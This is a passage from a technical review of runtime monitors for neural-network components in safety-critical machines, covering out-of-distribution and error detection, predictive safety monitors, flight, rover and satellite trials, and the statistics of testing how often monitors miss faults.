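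They first simulated a perfect OOD detector from their own record of which images were unfamiliar. When the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of things, which the network always misclassifies, the detector still missed a median of more than 7 per cent of the network's errors, because the network had also misclassified some familiar images. When the unfamiliar images were altered ones, the detector missed a larger share of the errors and also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly.

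The share of missed errors would be much larger in a system that rarely receives unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a network is wrong on 5 per cent of familiar images and on every unfamiliar one. If half of 10,000 images are unfamiliar, the network makes 5,250 errors, and a perfect OOD detector misses the 250 on familiar images, or about 5 per cent. If only 100 of the images are unfamiliar, the network makes 595 errors, and the same detector misses 495, or 83 per cent.

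A more accurate network makes fewer such errors, but Kaakai and Raffi note that a target such as 99.9 per cent correct inside the ODD is very difficult to reach in practice. A network that met this target and made one estimate per second would still make about 86 wrong estimates a day on inputs inside the ODD.

Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors in pairs across all 54 cases, once by how well they detected unfamiliar images and once by how well they detected errors. The two rankings differed. A monitor called Outside-the-Box, which records the range of the network's internal values for each category during training and rejects inputs whose values fall outside it, clearly caught the largest share of errors. The comparison on unfamiliar images did not show this advantage, so a developer who relied on that comparison might have chosen a monitor that misses more errors. For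 the other five monitors, the researchers used the threshold that scored best, which a developer cannot know in advance.

The target also affects how developers should build the monitor. One of the networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and a monitor that treats all training data as normal learns to accept inputs like those. A single stray image can also greatly widen a recorded range. Leaving out the misclassified images takes almost no extra work, and when Guérin and colleagues did so, a simple version of Outside-the-Box caught 77 per cent of errors on average instead of 75. About 68 per cent of its rejections were justified in both versions.

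*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* describes a monitor built from recorded examples, including the model's errors. It groups the examples into boxes, marks each box according to whether the model was right there, and rejects an input that falls into a box where the model was wrong. This can catch errors on familiar inputs if someone has recorded similar errors. *Trust Your Generator* (2024) describes a monitor that also learns from failures, including ordinary images that the researchers altered until the classifier got them wrong.

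No monitor can be expected to find all of a model's errors. If a model answers only yes or no, reversing the answers flagged by a perfect monitor would correct every mistake, so detecting every error is as hard as the original task. Out-of-model-scope detection is still the better way to score a monitor, because it counts the errors the monitor misses.

### Predicting a safety violation

A wrong output matters most when it leads to an accident, and some monitors try to predict accidents directly. Lin and colleagues, whose 2025 method predicts a car's path, first tested whether unfamiliar inputs lead to failure. In their test, a small neural network learned in a simulator to keep a pole balanced on a cart by pushing the cart left or right, a standard exercise called the cart-pole. They then changed gravity and the pole's length and mass, which produced movements unlike those in training, and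 ran 100 simulations of up to 20 steps at each setting.

A run was safe if the pole stayed within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre. The safety score was the smallest margin at any time t during the run:

ρ = min_t min(12 − |θ_t|, 2.4 − |x_t|)

Here θ is the pole's angle in degrees and x is the cart's position. If the pole's largest lean is 5 degrees and the cart's greatest distance from the centre is 0.4 units, ρ is the smaller of 7 and 2.0, which is 2.0. A positive ρ means the run stayed within both limits.

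At many settings, the movements became far less likely relative to the training data, but the safety score stayed high. The controller handled changes in the pole's mass well on average, but it did worse as gravity increased and at certain pole lengths. A monitor that rejected everything unfamiliar would have caught these failures, but it would also have stopped many runs that the controller could complete.

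Lin and colleagues designed their monitor to warn when a system is about to break a stated safety rule, such as keeping a set distance from obstacles. For a car, a network predicts the next five states (position, speed and heading) from the last five. The monitor raises an alarm if the smallest safety margin along the predicted path is less than an allowance for error, which depends on how much earlier predictions overestimated the margin.

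Suppose the predicted margin is 0.2 metres, and nine out of ten earlier predictions overestimated the margin by no more than 0.3 metres, if at all. The monitor then raises an alarm, although the predicted path breaks no rule.

In unfamiliar conditions, the predictions get worse, the allowance grows, and false alarms become more frequent. To counter this, the researchers saved the stretches of driving that the network had predicted badly, grouped them, and trained an extra network on each group. During operation, the monitor picks the network whose training data best match the car's recent movements.

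The method was tested on a model car in a corridor with four right-angled turns and on a race car among other vehicles. The table gives the share of safety violations the monitor predicted, then the share of its alarms that were false. A missed detection here is a violation the monitor failed to predict.

| Unfamiliar condition | Prediction alone | With the allowance | With the allowance and extra networks |
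|---|---|---|---|
| Model car, 5 of 21 distance readings missing | 48%, 0% false | 56%, 8% false | 94%, 24% false |
| Model car, strong noise in the distance readings | 79%, 3% false | 96%, 39% false | 98%, 21% false |
| Race car, up to five other vehicles instead of one | 82%, 29% false | 97%, 46% false | 98%, 41% false |

With both additions, the average warning came almost five steps ahead, and five is the most the method allows. The model car also came too close to the walls in familiar conditions, with all its distance readings intact. Prediction alone warned of only 40 per cent of those violations. The allowance raised this to 90 per cent, but 44 per cent of the alarms were then false.

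The best results came only after the extra networks had learned from driving in the new conditions, including runs that ended in a crash. The middle column is a better guide to a first encounter with such conditions. There, the monitor predicted little more than half of the violations when five readings were missing. Lin and colleagues also assume that the monitor knows the exact positions of the car and every obstacle, so these must not come from the suspect model. They scored the alarms on recorded runs, so the tests do not show whether five steps would have been enough for a fallback.

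*Predictive Monitoring of Black-Box Dynamical Systems* describes how to predict a system's next states from its recent ones without a learned predictor. The method estimates rates of change from past measurements, extrapolates them and calculates an upper bound on the error. It too requires reliable measurements of the quantity that has to stay within limits.

### Monitors learned from simulated failures

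Engineers can also search for dangerous conditions before the system goes into service. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* (Torfah and Seshia, 2022) defines the ODD as the conditions under which using the component does not endanger the system. Engineers have to find the boundary of such an ODD by testing, because they do not know at the start of a project where the system fails.

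A monitor for such a domain has to judge whether the system will stay safe. *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees* (Cluitmans, 2025) defines a series of observations as inside the ODD if every run of the system that could have produced it stays safe for a further d steps. The monitor tries to predict this from the observations alone.

Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, learned such a monitor for a simulated aircraft that uses a camera to taxi. A neural network estimated the aircraft's distance from the runway's centreline, and the researchers had no information about the network's training images. The aircraft had to come within 2.5 metres of the centreline in 10 seconds and stay there. The researchers varied the time of day, clouds, rain and starting position across 500 simulated runs.

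For each moment in these runs, the researchers recorded the conditions and whether the aircraft mostly met the requirement over a ten-step window starting five steps later. The delay was meant to give the fallback time to act. An algorithm then learned a decision tree, a series of simple questions about the conditions that ends in "alarm" or "no alarm". The tree did not use the camera image or the network's estimate, because the monitor had to judge whether those could be trusted.

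The first monitor raised most of its alarms between noon and 6 p.m. in clear weather. At those times the aircraft's own shadow caused the network to make errors, and in most simulations the aircraft left the runway. On very cloudy afternoons, when there was no shadow, alarms were much rarer. Clear afternoons are ordinary conditions for an airport, and a pilot would probably not have thought to exclude them from the ODD.

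Even with this monitor, the aircraft often left the runway near the markers at 1,000 feet, where long black skid marks covered the centreline. The researchers added information about skid marks and had the monitor process ten steps at a time. The new monitor raised an alarm after ten steps on a marked stretch, and a stand-in for a human pilot steered the aircraft back to the centre. The aircraft recovered from short patches without help. Torfah and colleagues illustrate these results with example runs and do not give rates of missed detections or false alarms. A real aircraft would also need a source of information about skid marks that does not rely on the suspect network.

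Engineers can make this search for remaining failures systematic by starting with a rough monitor and running the simulator with and without it. Any run in which the monitor misses a failure or raises a needless alarm is a counterexample, which they use to correct the monitor before the next round. Zheng and colleagues point out that counterexamples can also expose a mistaken assumption or an incomplete requirement. They add that a formal specification does not give the right threshold for intervention, so engineers have to calibrate it by testing.

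Cluitmans applied a version of the method to a simulated car that had to avoid a parked car and braked at each alarm. Very few collisions remained in simple scenarios, and the alarm rate was stable, but in more complex scenarios the decision trees overfitted their training runs and raised far more alarms than the number of collisions justified. Cluitmans suggests other kinds of classifier for such cases.

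Cluitmans also counted collisions rather than missed detections alone, because a braking car can still crash after a correct alarm.

### The case for rejecting unfamiliar inputs anyway

If no test has covered a region, nobody can tell whether a correct output there is more than luck. The fuel-temperature network was almost as accurate in severe pump failures as in familiar ones, but nobody could have known this before Chen and colleagues simulated the severe failures. Engineers can add those simulations to the monitor's examples so that it will accept similar readings. Gathering more evidence is a better remedy for this kind of needless rejection than loosening the threshold.

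Monitors that predict errors or accidents also depend on evidence, which may not cover an unfamiliar input. Torfah and colleagues' first monitor had no information about skid marks and let the aircraft drive off the runway. A monitor trained on known failures may miss a cause that nobody simulated. A check for unfamiliar inputs does not need a list of causes, but it will miss any that leave the input looking normal.

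However, needlessly rejecting an input can also do harm. Torfah and colleagues argue against a monitor that never misses a failure, because it would raise so many alarms that people would start to ignore them. They prefer to allow both false alarms and missed failures, but give missed failures more weight. The fallback itself can also be dangerous, as when a drone lands on a road.

A simple comparison shows how much depends on the fallback. Let E be the harm from a dangerously wrong output, F the expected harm from using the fallback, and p the probability that the output is dangerously wrong. If an output that is not dangerously wrong does no harm, rejecting the input is safer when

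p > F / E

If the fallback does a thousandth as much harm as a dangerously wrong output, rejecting the input is safer unless the probability of such an output is below 0.1 per cent. Engineers usually have no evidence that the probability is that low for an unfamiliar input, so they should reject it. If the fallback does half as much harm as the wrong output, rejection is safer only when the output is more likely than not to be dangerously wrong, and many unfamiliar inputs would not meet that condition.

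Rejecting every unfamiliar input therefore suits systems that rarely receive one and have a safe fallback that causes little disruption. A network that advises reactor operators is a good candidate, since they can ignore its advice and follow their existing procedures. It has few inputs, these obey known physics, and a simulator can fill many of the gaps in its training data. The policy also suits outputs whose errors nobody could discover afterwards, such as an estimate of a fuel temperature that no sensor measures.

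A household robot encounters unfamiliar objects in every new home, and a car or drone encounters them on most journeys. A machine that stopped each time would be nearly useless, and a car that brakes without reason on a motorway creates a hazard. For these systems it makes more sense to predict whether a collision is coming, provided the prediction uses measurements independent of the suspect model.

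Some machines can respond in stages. A drone might react to an unfamiliar image by slowing down, keeping further away from obstacles and staying close to a landing place, while only a predicted collision would trigger the fallback. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a drone avoid aggressive manoeuvres where it has little data, which limits the damage from a bad prediction. A reactor's emergency shutdown has no intermediate stage, so its designers must decide in advance whether an unfamiliar reading is reason enough to stop the plant.

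## What have trials on aircraft and other machines shown?

Recorded data can show which inputs a monitor would have rejected, and a simulation can also show what the machine would have done next. Hardware adds delays, friction and sensor faults that simulators leave out, and service adds conditions that nobody planned for. Most counts of missed detections and false alarms so far come from simulation. Trials on real aircraft and spacecraft have revealed more about the learned components than about their monitors.

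### A drone that looks for people on a landing site

An air taxi must not land where someone is standing. In *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (2025), Torens, Jünger and colleagues tested a network designed to detect people in images from an onboard camera, together with a monitor that checks when the network can be trusted. They used a six-rotor drone in place of an air taxi and mannequins in place of people. The network was a small version of a standard object detector and was trained on a database of aerial images and on pictures from earlier flights.

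The German Aerospace Center team set wider limits for the aircraft than for the network. European aviation guidance also distinguishes between these two sets of limits. The drone could fly at up to 100 metres and 15 metres per second. The network's operational design domain (ODD) covered only heights of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres per second and camera angles within 10 degrees of vertical. The researchers based these limits on the available training data and their engineering judgement.

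Four sub-monitors compare the flight with the ODD:

- The altitude monitor matters because people look smaller from higher up. Satellite navigation gives the height above a mathematical model of the Earth's surface, so the software subtracts the height of the terrain, which it looks up on a map.
- The velocity monitor guards against motion blur.
- The camera-angle monitor uses the drone's attitude, because the camera is fixed to the drone and tilts whenever the drone speeds up or brakes.
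- The geofence monitor keeps the drone over the airfield, where the background is plain and familiar. It uses four overlapping areas, one for each part of the mission. The team also checked that the drone stayed in a "tube" around its planned route and reached each waypoint in time.

A fifth monitor examines the image itself. It measures brightness, saturation, the quantity of edges, and entropy, which is low when an image has little contrast:

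H = −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i)

Here p(i) is the share of pixels with grey level i. With 256 grey levels, H can be at most 8, so the monitor divides H by 8. An image of a single grey level scores 0, one that is half black and half white scores 1/8, and one that uses all the levels equally scores 1. The researchers fitted a curve to each property's values in the training images and set cut-offs where there were too few images to justify trusting the network. They also used the Mahalanobis distance to judge the four properties together.

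A safety switch combines the monitors' results and marks the network's detections as trustworthy only if both the flight is inside the ODD and the image is in distribution. The software draws the detections and the monitors' results onto the video and sends it to an operator on the ground. The intended fallback is a human pilot, who can still see the image and judge whether anyone is there.

In October 2022, the drone made twelve flights and recorded 6,993 images. Six of the flights deliberately broke the ODD's limits, for example by flying at 80 metres or with the camera tilted by 45 degrees. The researchers labelled 587 randomly chosen images by hand. The network found 51 per cent of the figures in these images, and 74 per cent of its detections were right. For the images inside the ODD, the two rates were 87 and 96 per cent.

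This is good evidence that the ODD separates favourable conditions from bad ones. But the size of the improvement depends on which flights were chosen, and several were far outside the limits. No flight took place at 55 metres or at 12 metres per second, so the trial does not show whether the limits are in the right place. The results also omit how many correct detections the monitor would have discarded.

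Even inside the ODD, the network missed 13 per cent of the figures, and the ODD check accepts those images. The network can process up to 15 images a second, so a hovering drone would get many chances to see a person. But someone who blends into the background in one image will probably do so in the next.

For the last flight, the team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens. This hardly changed brightness, saturation or entropy, but it lowered the edge score, which was at most 0.01 in the blurred images and at least 0.1 in the others. A single threshold could therefore separate the two groups perfectly.

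Other kinds of blur are harder to detect. Dario and colleagues adapted the image monitor for their runway detector and tested it on artificially degraded images. At medium defocus, the monitor rejected every image, although the detector was right on 58 per cent of them. With a medium blur like frosted glass, the detector was wrong on 39 per cent of images, but the monitor caught fewer than one in six of these errors.

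Dario and colleagues tested their full set of three monitors on 2,212 undegraded images. The monitors reduced the share of images with an accepted error from 20.2 to 10.5 per cent, but they also rejected correct results on 31.1 per cent of the images, or nearly two in five of all correct results. Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

The German flights tested the monitor on real images but did not test the handover to the fallback, because the monitor was not connected to the autopilot and could not change the drone's course. The network and the monitor also shared a computer, although certification would require independent hardware. As a precaution, the team did use separate flight controllers for flying the drone and for the monitor, because the monitor's sensor data required an unstable version of the controller's software.

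*Specifying Monitors for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Schirmer, 2026) reports further flight tests in which monitors written as formal specifications safeguarded learned components and drone operations. The thesis also presents a way to split a flight log into segments and match each to part of the specification, which helps engineers find out what went wrong.

### A simulated aircraft on the runway centreline

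Engineers can search for the conditions in which a network fails instead of setting limits by judgement. He and Schumann (2024) did this in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, a study at NASA's Ames Research Center of an uncrewed aircraft that taxies along a runway. A network receives images from a camera on the right wing and estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline. A simple controller uses these estimates to steer while the aircraft rolls at a constant low speed. The researchers received two trained networks for the task and tested them in a commercial flight simulator.

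The simulator works in real time, and each run down the runway takes about three minutes. Testing four conditions at ten values each would take 10,000 runs, or about three weeks. The researchers' analysis tool, SYSAI, needs fewer runs because it chooses each one using the earlier results:

1. It fits a statistical model that predicts the system's performance from the test conditions.
2. It selects the conditions from which it would learn most, with a preference for those near the estimated boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour.
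3. It runs the simulator under those conditions and updates the model with the result.

The tool can then describe the safe region with a simple shape, such as an ellipse, that a monitor can check quickly. The researchers turned several of the weaknesses they found into runtime checks:

| Weakness found in simulation | Check during operation |
|---|---|
| From some combinations of starting position and heading, the aircraft strayed more than 40 feet from the centreline | The starting point must lie inside the estimated safe region |
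| Performance fell in the afternoon, when the aircraft's shadow lay on the runway | The system may operate only between 9 a.m. and 2.30 p.m. |
| Network 1 failed when dirt covered certain parts of the lens; network 2 was worse overall but less sensitive to dirt | If dirt appears in those parts, switch to network 2 |
| Each network was more accurate on a different side of the centreline | Use the network that is better on the current side |

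The shadow is the same problem that Torfah and colleagues found in their taxiing simulation. In this case, the analysed network had learned only from images taken at 9 a.m. The resulting check is rather loose, because it allows operation until 2:30 p.m., while He and Schumann describe performance as falling after 2 p.m. Clock time is also a crude substitute for the sun's position, which at a given hour changes with the season.

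The researchers list 28 requirements in all, which a monitoring program called R2U2 checks using signals read once a second. Some have a time limit. For example, an aircraft that is already well to the right of the centreline must not point further right for more than ten seconds. The aircraft keeps drifting during that time, so the check has to start counting while there is still enough room. Other checks detect network outputs that freeze or jump about, and steering that oscillates.

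When the active network breaks a requirement, the system switches to the other network if that one suits the current conditions. If neither network qualifies, a verified fallback component takes over, with some restrictions on operation. Switching networks lets the aircraft continue its task, but the safety of the switch depends on how well the simulations revealed the second network's weaknesses.

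Some of the checks also depend on the network they are meant to supervise. The starting position comes from the navigation system, but later distances from the centreline come from the network. If the network outputs the wrong side of the centreline, the system may select the wrong network, and the check for drifting to the right may not respond.

A poor estimate does not always require a switch. Both networks gave poor estimates in some regions, but the complete system steered satisfactorily with either one because the controller tolerated the errors.

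He and Schumann give the tracking system's success rates at different times of day, but not how many failures the finished set of checks missed or how many false alarms it raised. Their study supports the method of finding weak regions before choosing what to monitor, but it does not show whether these 28 checks would keep a real aircraft on the runway.

### A pendulum and a rover with a trusted side

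In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) let a monitor take control from a neural network on two real machines. The machines were an inverted pendulum, with a pole that swings freely at the end of a motor-driven arm, and a wheeled rover that had to drive along a corridor.

Each machine had a single computer board. A program called a hypervisor divided the board into two virtual machines, each with its own processor cores and memory. The trusted virtual machine read the sensors needed for safety, ran the monitor and the safe controller, and drove the motors. The untrusted one ran the neural network and could only propose commands by sending messages, so a crash or cyberattack there could not reach the motors directly.

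This separation takes extra work. Each network or USB port can belong to only one side, and the team needed several attempts to divide the rover's devices and processor cores. The pendulum's trusted side used a small real-time operating system, while the rover's used a reduced version of Linux because its sensors needed Linux software.

The pendulum's monitor uses the angles and speeds of the arm and pole to calculate xᵀPx, the ellipsoid measure introduced with the Simplex architecture. If the value reaches 1, the safe controller takes over. The network regains control only when the value falls below 0.1. The monitor also checks whether the network's commands arrive on time.

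In the test, someone pushed the pendulum. The network's response drove it close to instability, and the monitor switched to the safe controller, which brought the pole back towards upright before the network resumed control.

To save computing time, the monitor checks the pendulum's present state and does not predict the effect of the next command, so in principle a single bad command could take the pendulum beyond recovery before the monitor reacts. Nesti and colleagues never saw this happen. They also simulated the pendulum from states at the edge of the ellipsoid, with its parameters varied by 5 per cent, and found none from which the safe controller failed.

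Timing was also tight. The longest of 10,000 exchanges with the network took 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds available. If a command came late, the safe controller would take over, so the small margin is more likely to cause needless switches than a fall.

A laser scanner on the rover measures the distance straight ahead and at 45 degrees to each side, and the network converts these three distances into a speed and a turning rate. The monitor uses the same distances to define three zones. It limits the speed to 1.5 metres per second in the outer zone and 1 metre per second in the middle zone. In the inner zone, it stops the rover until a person acknowledges the stop.

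| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Constant command of almost 3 metres per second towards a wall | The zones slowed the rover in steps, and it did not collide |
| Normal run through the corridor, about 20 metres long | The rover reached the end without a safety stop |
| Cardboard box thrown in front of the rover | The monitor commanded a stop within 100 milliseconds |
| Network's speed command doubled, to imitate a cyberattack | The rover weaved, the monitor limited its speed, and it reached the end without a safety stop |

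In the last test, the network drove faster than it ever had in training, which Nesti and colleagues think is probably why the rover weaved towards the walls. The monitor limited the speed because the walls were too close, and had no measure of how unfamiliar the conditions were. The researchers left out-of-distribution (OOD) detection for future work, so the trial supports checking the machine's state with trusted measurements but gives no evidence about recognising unfamiliar inputs.

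The rover's protection was also weaker at the sides. Larger side zones would have caused many needless stops in a corridor two metres wide, so the team kept them small and relied on the network's normal limit of 1 metre per second. The test at almost 3 metres per second covered only the zones in front. The published results for both machines show single runs and give no failure rates.

### Robots, cars and spacecraft

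*Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026) describes a learned monitor for a walking robot. The monitor switches from the walking controller to a balancing controller if it predicts a state from which the robot cannot recover, or if its prediction is too uncertain. It reduced failures at every strength of disturbance, especially when the walking controller received noisy or missing sensor readings. Under the strongest disturbances, a confident prediction of failure came an average of 0.58 seconds before the robot's torso hit the ground. That may be enough time to soften a fall, but the average does not show how short the shortest warnings were. The tests on a real robot were demonstrations without measured failure rates.

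A monitor can also keep a vehicle safe but let it follow the wrong command. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), researchers injected faults into the high-level commands given to a car. Checks on the car's immediate safety were not enough to keep it on its mission, because a car can avoid every collision and still obey a command to enter a restricted zone. A small test in which a pretrained neural network issued the commands, with 36 runs per method, led to the same conclusion. Such systems also need to check whether each command fits the mission.

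Two spacecraft projects limit a learned or complex controller in different ways. According to *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026), one team tested a backup controller on a ground-based spacecraft simulator, where it kept a target in the line of sight. Its guarantee holds only if the limit on disturbances is known, and capturing a satellite would also require models of contact between the two bodies. On the International Space Station, a neural network gave a free-flying robot a starting guess for its path and a conventional optimiser then applied the safety constraints, so the network's output never controls the robot directly.

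### A neural controller in orbit

Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *LeLaR*, tested a neural controller on InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram German research satellite. The network turns the satellite by changing the speed of three reaction wheels. The researchers trained it entirely in simulation, and it first controlled the satellite on 30 October 2025.

A monitor called the Safety Cage runs in parallel with the controller and compares the satellite's measurements with limits that operators can change by radio. The main limit in the experiments was the speed of the wheels, which determines how fast the satellite can turn. If the satellite and a wheel both start at rest, the satellite's turning rate is

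ω_satellite = (J / I) × ω_wheel

where J is the wheel's moment of inertia and I the satellite's about the same axis. At a wheel's full speed of 16,400 revolutions per minute, the satellite would turn at about 130 degrees per second about its widest axis, which could strain its flexible antennas. The limit of 1,500 revolutions per minute reduces this to about 12. About the long axis, the satellite turns more easily, and even the lower limit of 700 revolutions allows about 24 degrees per second. The Safety Cage therefore also needs its separate limit of 20 degrees per second on the satellite's rotation.

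If a measurement exceeds its limit, the Safety Cage switches off the controller and sends no more commands to the wheels. The satellite can then tumble safely because the solar panels on its long sides still collect enough power. An operator has to reset the system before the next experiment.

The researchers had trained an earlier version of the network without any limit on rotation, so it might have triggered the Safety Cage during large turns. They retrained it with a penalty for turning faster than 10 degrees per second. This precaution is useful for any monitored controller, because one that has learned to stay well inside the limits should need fewer interventions.

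In two test series in December 2025, the network completed all 13 manoeuvres to within 1 degree on each axis. The satellite's standard controller did so in 5 of 13, but its designers had tuned it for much looser requirements. The network also handled faults that the simulation had not included, such as wheels that did not respond for up to 20 seconds after being switched on.

The Safety Cage never intervened in any experiment. This is a good result for the controller, but it means the trial did not test the shutdown in orbit. The trial also provides little evidence about false alarms, since each experiment lasted at most 15 minutes. In one wheel test, the measured speed of a wheel jumped by about 185 revolutions per minute although the satellite's motion did not change. If that wheel had been turning at more than 515 revolutions per minute, the false reading would have exceeded the limit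 of 700 and could have shut down a controller that was working properly.

### Realism and evidence about the monitor

| Learned component | Setting | Could the monitor's verdict change what the machine did? | Evidence about the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel-temperature network (Chen and colleagues) | Simulation | No | Thousands of counted verdicts |
| Centreline tracking (He and Schumann) | Simulation | Yes, by design | Weak regions found, but no error rates for the finished checks |
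| Detection of people (Torens and colleagues) | Images recorded in real flight | No | Network's accuracy with and without the ODD limits |
| Pendulum and rover (Nesti and colleagues) | Laboratory hardware | Yes | Successful interventions in single runs |
| Satellite control (Djebko and colleagues) | Experiments in orbit | Yes | No interventions |

The satellite experiments come closest to operational use, although the standard controller still ran the ordinary mission. The F-16's Auto GCAS has rescued a pilot in real flight, but it supervises a person rather than a learned component.

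Engineers can test a monitor in a realistic trial without waiting for a dangerous fault. InnoCube's operators could lower the wheel-speed limit until an ordinary manoeuvre exceeds it, then check that the Safety Cage switches off the controller and the satellite stays safe. The German team could connect its monitor to the autopilot and cover the lens during a practice approach, with a safety pilot ready to take over. Such tests would measure the delay and the handover on the real machine, but not how many unexpected faults the monitor would miss.

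## How is a monitor tested when the model cannot be fully verified?

A trial on a real machine can show that a monitor and its fallback work together, but finding out how many faults the monitor misses takes hundreds or thousands of faults. Engineers have to create most of them in a simulator or by altering recorded data, since nobody wants them to happen in a running reactor. A thorough test has four steps:

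1. Work out from the hazard how often the monitor may miss a fault, how often it may raise a false alarm and how quickly it must respond.
2. Set the threshold on one set of data and measure the error rates on another.
3. Inject sensor faults and operating conditions that played no part in building the model or the monitor.
4. Run the monitor in the plant without authority, so that it judges every reading but cannot trigger the fallback.

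### From the hazard to the requirements

Ferreira and colleagues, who surveyed safety monitors for machine-learning perception, give the example of a mobile robot in a factory. A hazard analysis produces the objective that the robot must not collide with a person. Engineers turn this into a rule that a monitor can check by comparing the robot's braking distance with the distance to any obstacle its laser detects.

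Writing a safety requirement is harder when safety depends on what the obstacle is. A car's emergency braking system should stop for a pedestrian but may only need to slow down for a moving vehicle, and a laser cannot reliably distinguish the two. A camera image contains the information needed to do so, but no simple rule about pixel values expresses "do not hit a pedestrian". The requirement therefore has to apply to the model that detects pedestrians. Ferreira and colleagues list deriving such a requirement from the hazard as one of the field's open problems.

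The permitted miss rate depends on how often the monitor will be needed. Suppose analysts expect the fuel-temperature network to give a dangerously low estimate in ten episodes a year, and they will accept harm from this cause once in 100 years. The monitor and fallback together may then fail in at most one episode in 1,000. If the fallback fails once in 2,000 uses, that takes up half the allowance, so the monitor may miss only one episode in 2,000.

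The timing condition determines the permitted latency. In the earlier example, the hazard was 2.0 seconds away and switching and recovery took 1.1 seconds, which left 0.9 seconds for detection. Any later rejection should count as a miss in a test.

A monitor that checks ten readings a second makes 36,000 checks an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent gives

36,000 × 0.001 = 36 alarms an hour

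If the operators will tolerate one false alarm a day, the rate has to be below 1 in 864,000.

Each requirement also needs a confidence level, because a short test can produce a good result by luck. *Run-Time Monitors Design for Adaptive Radar Systems* (2023) specifies a maximum false-positive rate for a radar detector and a minimum confidence that the true rate is below that maximum. The operator gets a warning if the rate is too high or there is too little evidence to reach the required confidence.

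### Setting the threshold and judging it

Developers need at least three separate sets of data: one to train the model, one to set the monitor's threshold and one to test the result. They should keep all the readings from a run in the same set. Otherwise, neighbouring readings from the same pump failure could end up in different sets, and the test readings would be almost copies of readings already used.

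The test set also loses its value if developers use it to choose between designs. Suppose they try 20 detectors on the same 60 faults, and each detector has a true miss rate of 5 per cent. A single detector has a 4.6 per cent chance of catching all 60. If the detectors' misses are unrelated, the chance that at least one of the 20 catches all 60 is 61 per cent. The developers would probably choose that detector, although it is no better than the others.

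Research papers often summarise a detector by its area under the curve. The curve plots the share of bad inputs the detector rejects against the share of good inputs it rejects, at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen bad input gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen good one. A perfect detector has an area of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

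This area averages over all thresholds, but a plant uses only one, usually at a very low false-alarm rate. False-alarm rates below 0.1 per cent take up only a thousandth of the curve's width, so they hardly affect the area. Two imaginary detectors show how misleading this can be:

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | One good input in 1,000 scores higher than every bad input; the other good inputs score lower | Nine in ten bad inputs score higher than every good input; the rest look like good inputs |
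| Area under the curve | 0.999 | 0.95 |
| Bad inputs caught when the false-alarm rate must stay below 0.1 per cent | None | 90 per cent |

Detector A has the better area but is useless in this plant.

Other common scores fix the threshold at an unsuitable point. One is the share of bad inputs caught when the detector accepts 95 per cent of good ones. Rejecting the other 5 per cent would mean 1,800 false alarms an hour at ten readings a second. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, can be high even when the monitor catches nothing. If the model is wrong on 1 per cent of inputs, a monitor that never rejects anything is 99 per cent accurate.

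For a plant, the useful results are the monitor's miss rate, false-alarm rate and spread of latencies, all measured at the threshold the plant will use. They show how the monitor performs on data like the test data.

### How many trials are enough?

Suppose the monitor catches every fault in a test. If its true miss probability is p, the chance of catching n independent faults in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

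(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

The monitor must therefore catch about 3,000 faults without a miss to support a bound of one miss in 1,000. If it misses one, the test needs about 4,750 faults to support the same bound. The stricter limit of one in 2,000 from the reactor example would take about 6,000 faults with no misses.

In *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (2022), a martingale monitor detected a change in a camera's angle in all 100 trials with a change, after an average of 21.8 time steps, and raised no alarm in 100 trials without one. These results only support upper bounds of about 3 per cent on the rates of misses and false alarms. The monitor's threshold should keep false alarms below 1 per cent, but confirming that would take about 300 unchanged trials without an alarm. A further test in a flight simulator used 300 unchanged trials.

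The calculation assumes independent trials, but readings from one transient are not independent. If the monitor accepts a misleading reading from a stuck sensor, it will probably accept the next one, taken a tenth of a second later, because the two are nearly the same. A thousand such readings therefore provide little more evidence than the first.

The way trials are counted makes a large difference to the results for DARE, the distance method that accepted no wrong estimates in simulated pump failures. In the hotter test set, the network made 108,590 wrong estimates, but all its estimates came from 255 transients. Treating each wrong estimate as a separate trial would give an upper bound of about 3 misses in 100,000. If each transient counts as one trial, the bound is at best 3/255, or 1.2 per cent, about 400 times weaker.

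Counting a whole transient as one trial is cautious, because conditions do change during it. Statisticians use a rough formula for the number of independent readings that a run of m readings is worth:

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the monitor's errors within a run. A run of 2,000 readings with a correlation of only 0.1 provides about as much information as ten independent readings. Counting runs is safer because ρ is hard to estimate when the monitor has made no errors.

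Even 3,000 independent runs support the bound only for faults that occur in similar proportions to those in the test. The taxiing aircraft's guarantee from Sinha and colleagues includes a term for this. The full bound on the probability of a miss is

δ + 1/(N + 1) + TV

where TV is the total variation distance between the faults used to set the threshold and the faults met in service. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. If blinding by low sun accounts for 5 per cent of the recorded faults but 15 per cent of those in service, TV is at least 0.10, and a bound of 5 per cent rises to at least 15. Nobody can calculate TV before the system has been in service, so the formula shows how much a mismatch could matter but does not remove the problem.

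### Injected faults and unfamiliar conditions

For a reactor, engineers can replay a simulated transient and alter one signal at a time, for example by freezing it, adding an offset, letting it drift or delaying it. They know when the fault began and what the true fuel temperature was, so they can measure how often the monitor misses a fault and how long it takes to detect one.

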